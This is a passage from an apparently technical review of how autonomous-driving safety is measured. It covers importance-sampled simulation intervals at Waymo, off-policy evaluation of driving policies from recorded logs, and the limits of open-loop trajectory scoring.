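When γ is 0, every segment has the same chance of selection. The variance is smallest when γ is 1/2, which gives the same square-root rule as for scenarios with random outcomes. Sampling is called *defensive* when γ is below 1/2 and *greedy* when it is above 1/2. γ can be set from past data, and the suggested value is 1/2 when there isn't enough.

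### Adding an event type should never lower a bound

Waymo often reports rates for separate types of event and for all types combined. Suppose reviewers confirm 100 events of type A, each with weight 1, and one event of type B with weight 100, all from the same million miles. The estimated rate is 100 per million miles for type A and 200 per million miles for the two types combined.

The original Gamma method gives a 90% interval of 84 to 118 events per million miles for type A alone, but 68 to 565 for types A and B combined. The combined lower bound is below the bound for type A alone, even though adding type B events can't lower the rate. Two newer versions of the Gamma method have the same fault, with combined lower bounds of 68 and 81.

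The fault comes from summarising all the weights with a single mean and variance. The combined total has a variance of 100 × 1² + 100² = 10,100, almost all of it from the type B event. A Gamma distribution with this variance and a mean of 200 extends well below 84, although the hundred type A events make such a low total very unlikely.

The exponential bootstrap keeps the events separate, so in every repetition the type A events contribute about 100 and the type B event adds some positive amount. Its interval for both types is 103 to 576. Adding a new type of event raises both bounds, a property Chen and colleagues call *monotonicity*. With the Poisson bootstrap, adding a type never lowers a bound either, since the counts it draws can't be negative, but its intervals are too narrow when events are few.

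### A real application at Waymo

Chen and colleagues also report a real case that used millions of simulations and tens of thousands of human reviews. They don't disclose what the event was, and they rescaled the rates to hide the mileage. Reviewers confirmed 38 events in category A, with weights between 1 and 20, and one event in category B, with a weight of 385.

| Method | 90% interval, A alone | 90% interval, A and B |
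|---|---|---|
| Exponential bootstrap | 149 to 472 | 226 to 2,060 |
| Poisson bootstrap | 149 to 323 | 171 to 1,372 |
| Original Gamma method, adapted | 148 to 468 | 141 to 2,035 |

The estimate for category A is 231. The paper's estimate for both categories together is 385, which appears to be a mistake, because 385 is the weight of the category B event alone. The published weights add up to 615, and the interval of 226 to 2,060 fits that total.

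The single category B event therefore multiplied the estimate by almost three and the upper bound by more than four. The upper bound rose partly because the next weight increased. It was 73 for category A alone, the estimated root-mean-square weight, and rose to 385, the weight of the category B event, so the bound now allows for a second event of that weight. The effective sample size of the confirmed events fell from about 17 to 2.5.

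This interval is too wide to be much use for comparing releases, but it correctly reflects how little is known about category B. Waymo can also use it to decide which segments to review next. Sampling more of the segments that resemble the category B event would give any further events of that kind smaller weights.

### When the interval misses too often

Chen and colleagues tested the intervals on artificial data with a million candidates, about 1,000 of which were true events. They ran each setting 10,000 times, with reviewers checking up to 5% of the candidates. With very few reviews, the Poisson bootstrap's intervals missed the true rate almost every time. In most settings, the exponential bootstrap's 90% intervals missed it about 10% of the time, as they should.

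Greedy sampling was the exception. Even when the exponential bootstrap used the correct γ of 0.9, its intervals missed the true value somewhat too often for a range of small review budgets. With γ set incorrectly to 0.5, they missed it in more than 35% of repetitions for some budgets between 0.06% and 0.2% of the candidates. In another greedy setting, where the sampling probabilities did not follow the assumed formula, no method was reliable until there were enough reviews.

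For example, suppose there are 1,000 promising candidates, of which 1 in 4 is a true event, and 100,000 unpromising candidates, of which 1 in 400 is a true event. Each group then contains 250 true events. Reviewers have time to check 1,100 candidates.

| | Square-root rule (γ = 0.5) | Greedy sampling (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of review, promising | 10% | 43% |
| Chance of review, unpromising | 1% | 0.67% |
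| Weight of a confirmed event, promising | 10 | 2.3 |
| Weight of a confirmed event, unpromising | 100 | 148 |
| Expected number of confirmed events | 27.5 | 108 |
| Relative standard error | 33% | 39% |
| Chance of confirming no unpromising event | 8% | 19% |

Greedy sampling confirms four times as many events but gives a less precise rate. In 19% of samples, it confirms no events from the unpromising group. The estimate is then about 250 instead of 500, and the exponential bootstrap's upper bound is only about 320, even with the correct γ. The interval therefore misses the true value at least 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as it should. This is a milder version of the missed failure region in the braking example, and it also can't be detected from the sample.

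Sampling in two stages makes it easier to be greedy by accident, because the stages' exponents add up. If one team chose segments for simulation by the square-root rule and another chose candidates for review by the same rule, the overall γ would be about 1. In Chen and colleagues' test of two-stage sampling, each stage had an exponent of 0.25, and the exponential bootstrap was reliable for most budgets.

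The real application had a fitted γ of 0.9, so its intervals come from the kind of sampling where the method is least reliable. Chen and colleagues say that measuring sampling quality is still an open problem.

The same problem occurs outside driving. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), a paper on human ratings of a sample of items, examines a case where both the estimate and its estimated variance are unbiased. The intervals are still often too narrow, because the variance estimate is usually too small and occasionally far too large.

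Each of these intervals also describes only one release. Chen and colleagues leave intervals for the difference between two rates to future work, but suggest that the compound Poisson model could produce them if it allowed negative weights.

### Learning which segments to simulate

A model trained on earlier releases may not predict which segments are dangerous for a new one. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024), also from Waymo, improves these predictions with a few simulations of the new release before the main sampling begins.

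The test used 44,911 logged segments from a public Waymo dataset, each with 32 simulated outcomes. A segment's danger score was the 25th percentile of the smallest times-to-collision in its 32 outcomes. The most dangerous 1% of segments, about 449, counted as near-accident events.

The method summarises each segment in 12 numbers and fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the score of an unsimulated segment from the scores of similar ones and calculates the prediction's uncertainty. The method first simulates 20 random segments, then chooses two more batches, each limited to the equivalent of 15 full simulations. If P is the model's probability that a segment is a near-accident, the method picks the simulations that should most reduce the average of P(1 − P) over all segments. This favours segments whose outcome is uncertain and that resemble many others. The method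 can also get a rougher score from five outcomes instead of 32, which counts as 5/32 of a full simulation.

After this search, the method draws about 2,250 segments with probabilities proportional to P^2.5 and calculates the weighted rate from their full simulations. The model affects only the sampling probabilities, so its errors can make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

The table compares the methods at the same final sample size. The row for equal probabilities is calculated from the sample size and the 1% event rate.

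| How segments were sampled | Share of near-accidents found | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive method | 51% | 9% |
| Adaptive method, full simulations only | 39% | 10% |
| Cross-entropy method | 10% | 21% |
| Difficulty scores from earlier software | 5% | 23% |
| Random scores | 5% | 37% |
| Equal probabilities (calculated) | 5% | 21% |

The paper claims a variance 15 times smaller than that of naive Monte Carlo, but its "Monte Carlo" samples segments according to random scores, which gives them arbitrary, unequal weights and increases the variance. The reduction is about fivefold compared with sampling at equal probabilities. That is still a useful gain for 50 extra simulations, especially as neither the cross-entropy method nor the difficulty scores beat equal probabilities. The fivefold figure may be slightly too high, because Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues chose the exponent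 of 2.5 to minimise the variance in this experiment.

The method found about ten times as many near-accidents as equal-probability sampling would, which gives engineers more faults to correct. But one segment in a hundred was a near-accident, and crashes are far rarer, so the gain in estimating a crash rate could be quite different. The model must also be trained on a graded danger score, so it can't be used for events such as congestion if the only label is a reviewer's yes or no.

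## Estimating a new policy's safety by reweighting recorded driving

Waymo's method relies on simulating the logged segments. Off-policy evaluation, in its basic form, instead uses the recorded outcomes and gives more weight to recordings in which the driver acted as the target policy would have. Because it uses no driving simulator, the outcomes are free of simulator bias.

### A single decision

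Suppose a log contains 10,000 cut-ins. The human drivers braked in 9,800 of them and crashed twice. They swerved in the other 200 and crashed once. The target policy would swerve half the time.

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the target policy takes action a in state s, and b(a | s) the same probability for the behaviour policy. The importance weight of a recording is

w = π(a | s) / b(a | s)

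and the estimated crash rate is the average of w·y, where y is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A recording with braking has a weight of 0.5/0.98, or 0.51, and one with swerving has a weight of 0.5/0.02, or 25. The estimate is

(2 × 0.51 + 1 × 25) / 10,000 ≈ 0.26%

This is nearly nine times the human rate of 0.03%, but 96% of it comes from one crash. An exact 95% interval for the swerve crash rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. Even if the braking crash rate were known exactly, the target policy's rate could be from about half to more than 40 times the human rate.

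Another log might easily have led to the opposite conclusion. If the true swerve crash rate is 0.5%, about 37% of logs this size contain no swerve crashes and give an estimate of 0.01%, a third of the human rate. A relative standard error of 10% would require about 100 swerve crashes, and therefore about a million recorded cut-ins.

The estimate is unbiased only if the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take, which is the support condition now applied to actions. The tester must also know b, and the log must have the same scenario distribution as the driving of interest. Finally, the driver's choice must have depended only on information in the log and on chance unrelated to the outcome. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, calls this condition "no unmeasured confounding",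 and it is the hardest of the four to check.

### Several decisions in a row

For a longer recording, *trajectory importance sampling* multiplies the ratios of all the decisions:

w = ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

The probabilities of other road users' actions cancel, because those road users respond to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it. The tester therefore needs no model of the traffic. In accelerated sampling, the policy's probabilities cancelled instead, leaving those of the traffic.

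If the action probabilities are correct, this estimate has no bias, but its variance grows quickly as more weights are multiplied together. Suppose drivers choose independently between braking and swerving at each cut-in. Then 10,000 recordings have an effective sample size of 784 with one cut-in per recording, about 61 with two, and about five with three.

*Per-decision importance sampling* leaves out some of the ratios. If yₜ is 1 when an event happens at step t, the estimate is

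(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ w₁:ₜ yₜ

where w₁:ₜ is the product of the first t ratios in recording i. Later actions can't affect an earlier event, so their ratios would only add noise. This helps with events such as hard braking, which can happen early in a recording that then continues. It helps less with crashes, because a crash usually ends the recording and there are no later ratios to drop.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n reduces the variance further and introduces a small bias, which disappears as the log grows. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from recorded data, warns that even with both changes, the variance is too high in many practical problems.

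### Weighting by how often each situation occurs

Suppose two cut-ins are a minute apart, and by the second the traffic looks the same whether the driver braked or swerved at the first. Trajectory and per-decision weighting both still multiply the first ratio into the weight of a crash at the second cut-in. *Marginal importance sampling* avoids this by using a single ratio for each step:

w(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_b(s, a)

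Here d_π(s, a) is the share of all steps in which the target policy would be in state s and take action a, and d_b(s, a) is the same share for the behaviour policy. The event rate per step is the average of w(s, a)·y over the recorded steps. At each cut-in, the weight is again 25 or 0.51, however many cut-ins came before. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) gives a version in which later steps count for less. It also gives the support condition for that version, that the log must cover every state-action pair the target policy would reach.

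Nobody has seen the target policy drive, so the tester has to infer d_π from the log. One method uses the fact that the number of times a car visits a state must equal its starts there plus its arrivals from other states. The log shows how often each action leads from one state to another, and the target policy gives the probability of each action.

This inference is correct only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. If the state omits that the road is wet, for example, the visit shares will be wrong and the estimate will be biased. A driving state includes the positions and speeds of many road users, so it almost never repeats exactly. The tester therefore has to group similar states or fit a model across them, and either choice can add bias.

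### Predicting the outcome instead of weighting it

*Fitted Q evaluation* uses no weights and doesn't need to know b. Let Q(s, a) be the probability of a crash if the car takes action a in state s and the target policy drives from then on. The method learns Q by working backwards from the recorded outcomes:

1. Start with Q equal to zero everywhere.
2. Give each recorded step a label. If the step ended in a crash, the label is 1. Otherwise it is the current prediction for the next state s′, averaged over the target policy's actions: Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′). If the recording ended safely, the label is 0.
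3. Train a regression model, such as a neural network, to predict the labels from s and a. Its predictions become the new Q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Q settles.
5. Average Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) over the states in which the recordings begin.

Another approach is to use the log to learn a model of how states change after each action, and then run the target policy in that model. The model is a small simulator and has its own simulator bias. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes regression-based estimates in general as having low variance but some bias.

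The bias comes from applying what the model learned in one situation to another. Suppose the log also contains 5,000 swerves around parked cars, 5 of which ended in a crash. A model that treats all swerves alike estimates the crash rate from 6 crashes in 5,200 swerves, which gives 0.12%, with a 95% interval of 0.04% to 0.25%. Its estimate for the target policy is 0.07%, about a quarter of the weighted estimate. The interval is much narrower than before, but it is valid only if swerving at a cut-in is as safe as swerving around a parked car. The single crash in 200 swerves at cut-ins is too little evidence to check this.

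Guarantees for fitted Q evaluation usually assume *Bellman completeness*, meaning that the regression model can represent the labels that step 2 would produce from any earlier fit. This assumption is hard to verify for a neural network. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) drops it for the related problem of estimating visit ratios.

### Combining weights and predictions

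A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses weights to correct its errors. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) develops the version for single decisions. If q(s, a) is the model's predicted crash probability, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) q(sᵢ, a) + wᵢ (yᵢ − q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the predictions are correct. In the cut-in example, the predictions contribute 0.07%. The model predicted 0.23 crashes in the 200 swerves, but one occurred, and after weighting, this difference adds 0.19%. The total is again 0.26%. The correction removes the bias from the parked cars, but the estimate once more depends on one crash.

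For several decisions, the 2015 paper on reinforcement learning applies the same correction at each step, working backwards from the end of the recording:

Vₜ = Σₐ π(a | sₜ) Q(sₜ, a) + ρₜ (yₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ, aₜ))

Here ρₜ is the ratio π/b at step t, V is zero once the recording has ended, and the estimate is the average of V₁. On the paper's benchmark tasks, this estimate was much more accurate than importance sampling. Each ρₜ also multiplies the corrections from all later steps, so the ratios still multiply together.

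Good predictions reduce the variance only if the outcome is predictable. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, derive the lowest variance per recording that estimators of this kind can reach for a single decision:

E_b[w² σ²(s, a)] + Var[v(s)]

where σ²(s, a) is the variance of the outcome once the state and action are known, and v(s) is the target policy's true crash probability in state s. For a rare crash, σ² is almost the same as the crash probability, so even a perfect model removes very little variance. In the cut-in example, knowing the exact crash probabilities would reduce the variance by only about 0.5%. A doubly robust estimator has more to offer for an outcome such as the closest distance between two cars, which a model can often predict well.

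Kallus and colleagues also show how to combine logs from different drivers or releases. The best weights use the pooled probability of each action, which is the average of its probabilities under the behaviour policies, weighted by log size. Suppose the tester adds 1,000 cut-ins driven by an earlier release that swerved half the time. Swerves then make up 6.4% of the log instead of 2%, so their weight falls from 25 to about 8. The effective sample size rises from 784 to about 2,600 with 10% more recordings.

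### What makes driving a hard case

Driving software is usually close to deterministic, meaning it does the same thing given the same input. If the target policy always swerved at cut-ins, the 200 recorded swerves would each have a weight of 50 and the other 9,800 recordings a weight of zero. If the log came from an earlier release that always braked, it would contain no information about swerving, however long it was. When recordings contain many decisions, few are usable even if the driver usually agrees with the target policy. If a driver matches a deterministic target policy in 90% of decisions, independently each time, only about two in 10,000 recordings of 80 decisions will match it throughout and be usable.

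A deterministic target policy can also get an estimate of exactly zero if it would have acted differently before every recorded crash, because each of those crashes then has a weight of zero. The policy may avoid the humans' mistakes but make others that the log doesn't contain.

Steering and acceleration are continuous, so the chance that a human steered exactly as the target policy would have is zero. If both policies are somewhat random, the tester can replace the probabilities in the weight with probability densities. Suppose human steering follows a normal distribution, and the target policy's steering has the same average but a tenth of the standard deviation. The squared ratio of densities then averages about 7 for one decision and about 18,000 over five, so 10,000 recordings provide less information than one equally weighted recording. Steering more consistently may make the target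 policy safer, but it also makes the policy harder to evaluate. The tester can instead divide the actions into groups, such as gentle and hard braking, but the estimate then ignores differences within each group.

When the recorded driver is human, the tester also has to estimate b. The overall swerve rate of 2% may not apply to the scene of the swerve crash. If drivers in that scene swerve 4% of the time, the crash's weight should be 12.5, and the target policy's estimated crash rate falls to 0.14%. If they swerve 1% of the time, the weight is 50 and the estimate rises to 0.51%. The crash happened only once, so the tester has to estimate the scene's swerve rate from other scenes that seem similar.

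*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) addresses why estimated probabilities sometimes work better than the true ones. Suppose the true swerve probability is 2%, but by chance the log contains 230 swerves instead of the expected 200. Weights based on the true 2% give swerves too much influence, while weights based on the observed 2.3% correct for the surplus. A badly chosen model of the driver still biases the result.

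In public datasets, even the actions may be estimates. In *From Imitation to Optimization*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained driving policies on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The paper calculated each acceleration and steering angle from the car's recorded movement, using a model of how cars move, and limited the results to a plausible range. An error in a reconstructed action changes the action's probability and therefore the weight.

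Finally, logs contain very few crashes. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, ten million miles of human driving would include about 38. If the driver's actions matched the target policy's in one of every 50 crashes, the log would contain fewer than one usable crash on average.

### How wide the high-confidence bounds are

With so few usable crashes, an estimate needs a bound that allows for large weights that happen not to appear in the sample. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive a lower bound on a policy's average reward. Their starting point is the fact that standard bounds depend on M, the largest value that a weighted result could possibly take. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, gives

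average − M √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with confidence 1 − δ.

They tested several bounds on a toy problem in which a car has to climb a hill. Each of the 100,000 recordings contained 20 decisions, and the reward was between 0 and 1. The ratio for one decision could be as high as about 3, so M was more than a billion, but the largest weighted result in the data was about 316. The average weighted reward was 0.191.

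| Method | 95% lower bound on the average reward |
|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest observed result | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses M and the observed variance | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, which uses M | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are useless, since the reward can't be negative. Thomas and colleagues avoid M by capping each weighted result at a limit c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They use a twentieth of the data to choose c and calculate the bound from the rest:

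capped average − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where n is the number of recordings left and V is the variance of their capped results. The last term has the same form as the second margin in Dietrich and colleagues' bound. The best limit for the hill problem was around 100.

A safety test needs an upper bound on the crash rate, and capping the weights could undercount the most heavily weighted crashes. The first of two alternatives is to leave the crash weights uncapped and add both margins to the estimate, replacing c with the largest possible weight, 25. In the cut-in example, the upper bound on the target policy's crash rate is then 3.1% with 95% confidence, or about 100 times the human rate. If each recording contained two such cut-ins, the largest weight would be 625 and the last term alone would be 54%.

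The second alternative is to give each recording without a crash a reward of 1 and calculate a lower bound on the average reward. In the cut-in example, this gives an upper bound of 12% on the crash rate, and capping doesn't improve it. The bound is wider because the safe recordings also have unequal weights, which adds variance. But it remains valid when the support condition fails, because an action missing from the log adds nothing to the estimated share of safe driving. In an ordinary crash estimate, a missing action adds nothing to the crash rate, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

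Thomas and colleagues also tested their method on advertising, using a simulator trained on visits to a large company's website. A new policy for choosing advertisements increased clicks by about 12%. They needed 2 million recordings of 20 decisions each to show with 95% confidence that it was better. Visitors clicked about 0.38% of the time, far more often than cars crash.

### When the log leaves out the driver's reasons

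These bounds account only for chance variation and assume that the log records everything that affected both the driver's choice and the outcome. That assumption can fail, for example when a driver glances over their shoulder and swerves only if the next lane is free, but the log records neither the glance nor what the driver saw.

Suppose the next lane is free in 80% of cut-ins. Drivers swerve 2.45% of the time when it is free and 0.2% of the time when it isn't, so they still swerve 2% of the time overall. Swerving into a free lane never causes a crash, but swerving into an occupied one causes a crash 25% of the time. Only 2% of recorded swerves are into an occupied lane, so the crash rate for swerves in the log is 0.5%, as in the original example. A target policy that swerves without regard to the next lane would find it occupied 20% of the time, which makes its swerve crash rate 5%. Its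 overall crash rate is then about 2.5%, almost ten times the estimate of 0.26%. A longer log would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 0.26%.

*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) describes this problem by dividing the state into a recorded part and a hidden part. The behaviour policy responds to both, while the target policy responds only to the recorded part. A real target policy may also have sensors that detect the next lane, but the log doesn't show what those sensors would have detected, so the tester can't use the log to calculate the policy's action probabilities.

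One response is to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden information could have influenced the driver. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) expresses this limit as a number Γ. In a given recorded state, a change in the hidden information can multiply the odds of choosing one action over another by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, the hidden information has no influence. In the example, the odds of swerving are about 12.5 times as high when the lane is free, so Γ is about 12.5.

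When only one decision is affected, the simplest lower bound is the weighted estimate divided by Γ, and the simplest upper bound is the estimate multiplied by Γ. The table shows these bounds for the cut-in example, except in the last row, where the lower bound assumes that none of the unrecorded outcomes are crashes and the upper bound assumes that all of them are. The ranges don't include chance variation, which would widen them.

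| Limit on hidden influence | Range for the target policy's crash rate |
|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 0.26% |
| Γ = 2 | 0.13% to 0.52% |
| Γ = 5 | 0.05% to 1.3% |
| Γ = 12.5 | 0.02% to 3.3% |
| No limit | 0.015% to 50% |

The log can't show which row applies. Someone who understands how drivers make decisions has to choose Γ.

Namkoong and colleagues derive tighter bounds for cases where a hidden cause affects only one decision. They search for the worst distribution of outcomes that Γ allows, using a regression that penalises errors in one direction Γ times as heavily as errors in the other. They tested the bounds on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, to judge whether doctors should give antibiotics immediately. The simulated doctors' first decision depended on hidden information with a Γ of 5. With the new bounds, they could conclude that immediate antibiotics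 were better for any Γ up to 5.6, compared with only 1.75 for the simple bounds.

The results are much worse if a hidden cause affects every decision. In an example from the same paper, a hidden coin toss alone determines the outcome, and it also makes one action more likely at every step. With Γ = 2 and ten decisions, off-policy evaluation gives a success rate of 97% for always taking that action and 3% for never taking it, although both true rates are 50%. Even with Γ = 1.1, applying the simple bound at each of 80 decisions widens it by a factor of about 2,000 in each direction.

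The assumption that only one decision is affected is hard to defend for driving, because a tired driver is tired for the whole journey. It is more plausible if the tester treats a whole manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, as a single decision. Long recordings are also a problem, because a car can make ten decisions in one second. The simulated sepsis patients needed at most five rounds of treatment, and Namkoong and colleagues report that beyond ten decisions the two policies overlapped too little for reliable estimates.

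*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives bounds for tasks without a fixed end, but demonstrates them only on a small grid world. Taufiq derives bounds without assuming any limit on hidden causes. He uses them to find cases where a simulation model does not match real data, which is possible even when the bounds are too wide to usefully estimate a policy's performance.

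### Few tests on real driving

Very few published studies have tested these estimators on recorded driving. The only one from 2025 or 2026 appears to be Li and colleagues' audit using Waymo data, in which the per-decision and doubly robust estimates diverged. So there is no good evidence that reweighting logs can measure a modern driving policy's crash rate, and the calculations above give strong reasons to doubt it.

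The method is more likely to work on narrower questions. It could compare the rate of a common event, such as hard braking, between two releases that differ in how often they choose each of a few manoeuvres. The earlier release would need to have chosen somewhat randomly and recorded the probability of each choice. This would make b known and remove most of the risk from hidden causes.

Researchers who train policies on logs could benefit from these estimators, but they tend to test their policies in simulators instead. Guillen-Perez scored his policies on 1,000 simulated scenarios. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) also trains a policy on recorded driving and tests it in simulation, both with traffic that reacts to the car and with traffic that doesn't.

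In this field, "off-policy evaluation" can also mean open-loop scoring, which uses no importance weights and doesn't estimate a crash rate. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from OpenPilot's developer Comma AI, uses the term for running a policy on 1,500 recorded segments and measuring how accurate its outputs are. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found that such scores poorly predict how a policy performs when it controls the car.

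## Scoring a policy on recordings without letting it drive

*Open-loop scoring* gives a policy the recorded sensor data from one moment of a drive and measures how far its planned path lies from the path the recorded driver took. The usual measure is the *average displacement error*:

ADE = (1/T) Σ |p̂ₜ − pₜ|

where p̂ₜ is the planned position at step t, pₜ is the recorded position, and T is the number of steps in the plan, which usually covers a few seconds. The tester averages this error over thousands of recorded moments. The calculation is fast, gives the same answer every time and needs no simulator. But the result is a distance in metres, and no formula turns that distance into crashes per mile.

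### How a small average error can hide a failure

In a log, every frame shows the road from where the human driver was. If the policy would have drifted slightly to the left, the next frame still shows the view from the human's path. On a real road, the car would now be left of that path, and the policy would have to correct the drift.

Let x be the car's distance from the human's path. Suppose that each second the policy adds a small error δ and steers back a share k of the distance it has already drifted:

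xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + δ − k xₜ

In the log, x is always zero, so the error after one second is δ whatever the value of k, and two policies that differ only in k get the same open-loop score. With δ at 5 cm and k at 0.2, a car driven by the policy settles 25 cm from the human's path, which is harmless. With k at zero, the car drifts another 5 cm every second and leaves the lane after 18 seconds, because a car 1.9 metres wide has about 90 cm to spare on each side of a 3.7-metre lane.

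Averaging also hides brief mistakes. Suppose policy A has an error of 0.30 metres in each of 10,000 frames. Policy B has an error of 0.29 metres in all but ten frames, where it fails to brake for a pedestrian and its error is 5 metres. B's average is 0.295 metres, so it gets the better score.

The score can also penalise good driving. If the human passed a parked van on the left, a policy that would safely pass on the right gets a large error, while a policy that follows the human's path but drives half a metre too close to the van gets a small error. Much recorded driving is also so easy that it doesn't separate good policies from bad ones. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, involve trivial straight driving. A network that received only the car's own motion, without camera images, matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes.

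### Comma AI's three policies

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* shows how misleading the score can be for software meant for real cars. Comma AI trained three steering policies. One learned only from recordings of human driving, and the other two practised in simulators built from recordings, where their steering changed what they saw next. One simulator, called *reprojective*, shifts recorded images to show the road from a slightly different position. The other, called a *world model*, is a neural network that generates the next image.

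Comma AI then ran closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, a separate simulator. In 24 scenarios, the car started slightly out of position and had to settle into a sensible place in its lane. In another 20, it had to complete a lane change.

| | Trained on recordings | Reprojective simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Lane-position tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
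| Lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The policy with the smallest error failed most of the tests. In the drift example, that policy would have a k close to zero. Human drivers rarely leave their lane by accident, so their recordings contain few examples of how to return to it.

Comma AI released the two simulator-trained policies to users of OpenPilot and collected about two months of data from 500 of them. The reprojective policy steered for 48.1% of the distance over 47,047 trips, and the world-model policy steered for 52.5% over 40,026 trips. The world-model policy was used slightly more even though it had the worst open-loop score. Usage is weak evidence about quality, because it also depends on the driver and the road, and it doesn't measure crash rates. A human supervised throughout, and a separate system controlled the speed.

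### An early measurement

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) measured how open-loop error relates to driving success. The team trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved each one at several stages of training. An automated expert controlled the throttle and brakes. The team compared each model's steering error on recordings with its success rate in 25 trips through an unfamiliar town in the rain.

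Among the half of models with the lowest error, the correlation between squared steering error and success was only 0.39 (ignoring the sign, since a lower error should mean more success). Absolute error correlated more strongly, at 0.61. A cruder measure, which checked only whether the model and the expert agreed on left, straight or right, reached 0.65.

Changing the recordings helped more than changing the formula. When Codevilla and colleagues disturbed the expert's steering so that the recordings included recoveries, the correlation for squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.54. Adding images from cameras facing 30 degrees to each side raised it to 0.77. Those images resemble what a car's camera records when the car is pointing the wrong way, so they give some information about k.

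The correlation is weak partly because of chance. With 25 trips, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, which lowers any correlation. But chance can't explain the difference between two models that Codevilla and colleagues examined closely. The two models had similar errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually after turning at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

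They also tested whether the score could be used to choose the best setting, such as the amount of training data, in 12 comparisons. Choosing by squared error found the best-driving model in six of them, compared with about four expected by chance. Choosing by how often the steering error exceeded 10% of the expert's steering angle found it in ten.

### Scoring the consequences of a plan

A tester can avoid penalising safe alternatives by checking where a plan leads, instead of how closely it matches the human's path. The benchmark in *NAVSIM* does this with a very short simulation. The policy sees real sensor data once and commits to a four-second plan. A simple model of the car follows the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for the scene is

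no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. A plan scores 0 if it hits another road user and the policy is at fault. A plan that needlessly keeps the car still can score 7/12, or about 0.58.

The benchmark also removes easy scenes, where holding speed and direction works well, and scenes where the human's own path scores badly. This filtering lowered the score for holding speed and direction from 79% to 22% of the maximum, and raised the human drivers' score from 91% to 95%.

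To check the score, the *NAVSIM* study ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned policies for 15 seconds at a time in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator. For every type of policy, the new score correlated better with the closed-loop results than a displacement-based score did. The correlation was higher when the closed-loop runs lasted only four seconds, as expected if errors build up over time.

### Pseudo-simulation

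*Pseudo-simulation* adds a test of recovery. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it works:

1. Before testing any policy, build a three-dimensional model of each recorded scene. Use it to render camera images from positions around where the human driver was four seconds later, at half-metre intervals up to two metres to either side and at five-metre intervals along the road.
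2. Score the policy's four-second plan from the original images, much as before, but with other vehicles that react to the car. Record where the plan ends.
3. Give the policy each set of rendered images and score its next four-second plan.
4. Average the scores from step 3, giving more weight to images from positions close to where the first plan ended, and multiply the average by the score from step 2.

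The weight for a position at distance d from the end of the first plan is proportional to

e^(−d²/2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls. This isn't an importance weight, because it depends on a distance and not on a ratio of probabilities. The weighted average therefore doesn't estimate how often anything happens.

In one test, rendering images from the original position lowered a policy's score from 62.3 to 61.0 out of 100, while rendering them from displaced positions lowered it to 44.2. Most of the drop therefore came from the policy's difficulty in recovering from displacement, not from flaws in the images.

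Cao and colleagues compared the method's scores with those from eight-second closed-loop runs of 83 policies in nuPlan. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test and almost zero for displacement error. The method ran the policy's software an average of 13 times per scene instead of 80. But the policies, like those in the *NAVSIM* study, received the true positions of other road users, so the correlation doesn't account for failures to detect them. Cao and colleagues also don't claim that their score predicts performance on real roads.

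### Giving more weight to uncertain moments

Aich and colleagues account for rare, decisive moments by giving more weight to the policy's errors on frames where it is uncertain. They run the policy several times on the same frame with random parts of its network switched off, and treat widely varying outputs as a sign of uncertainty.

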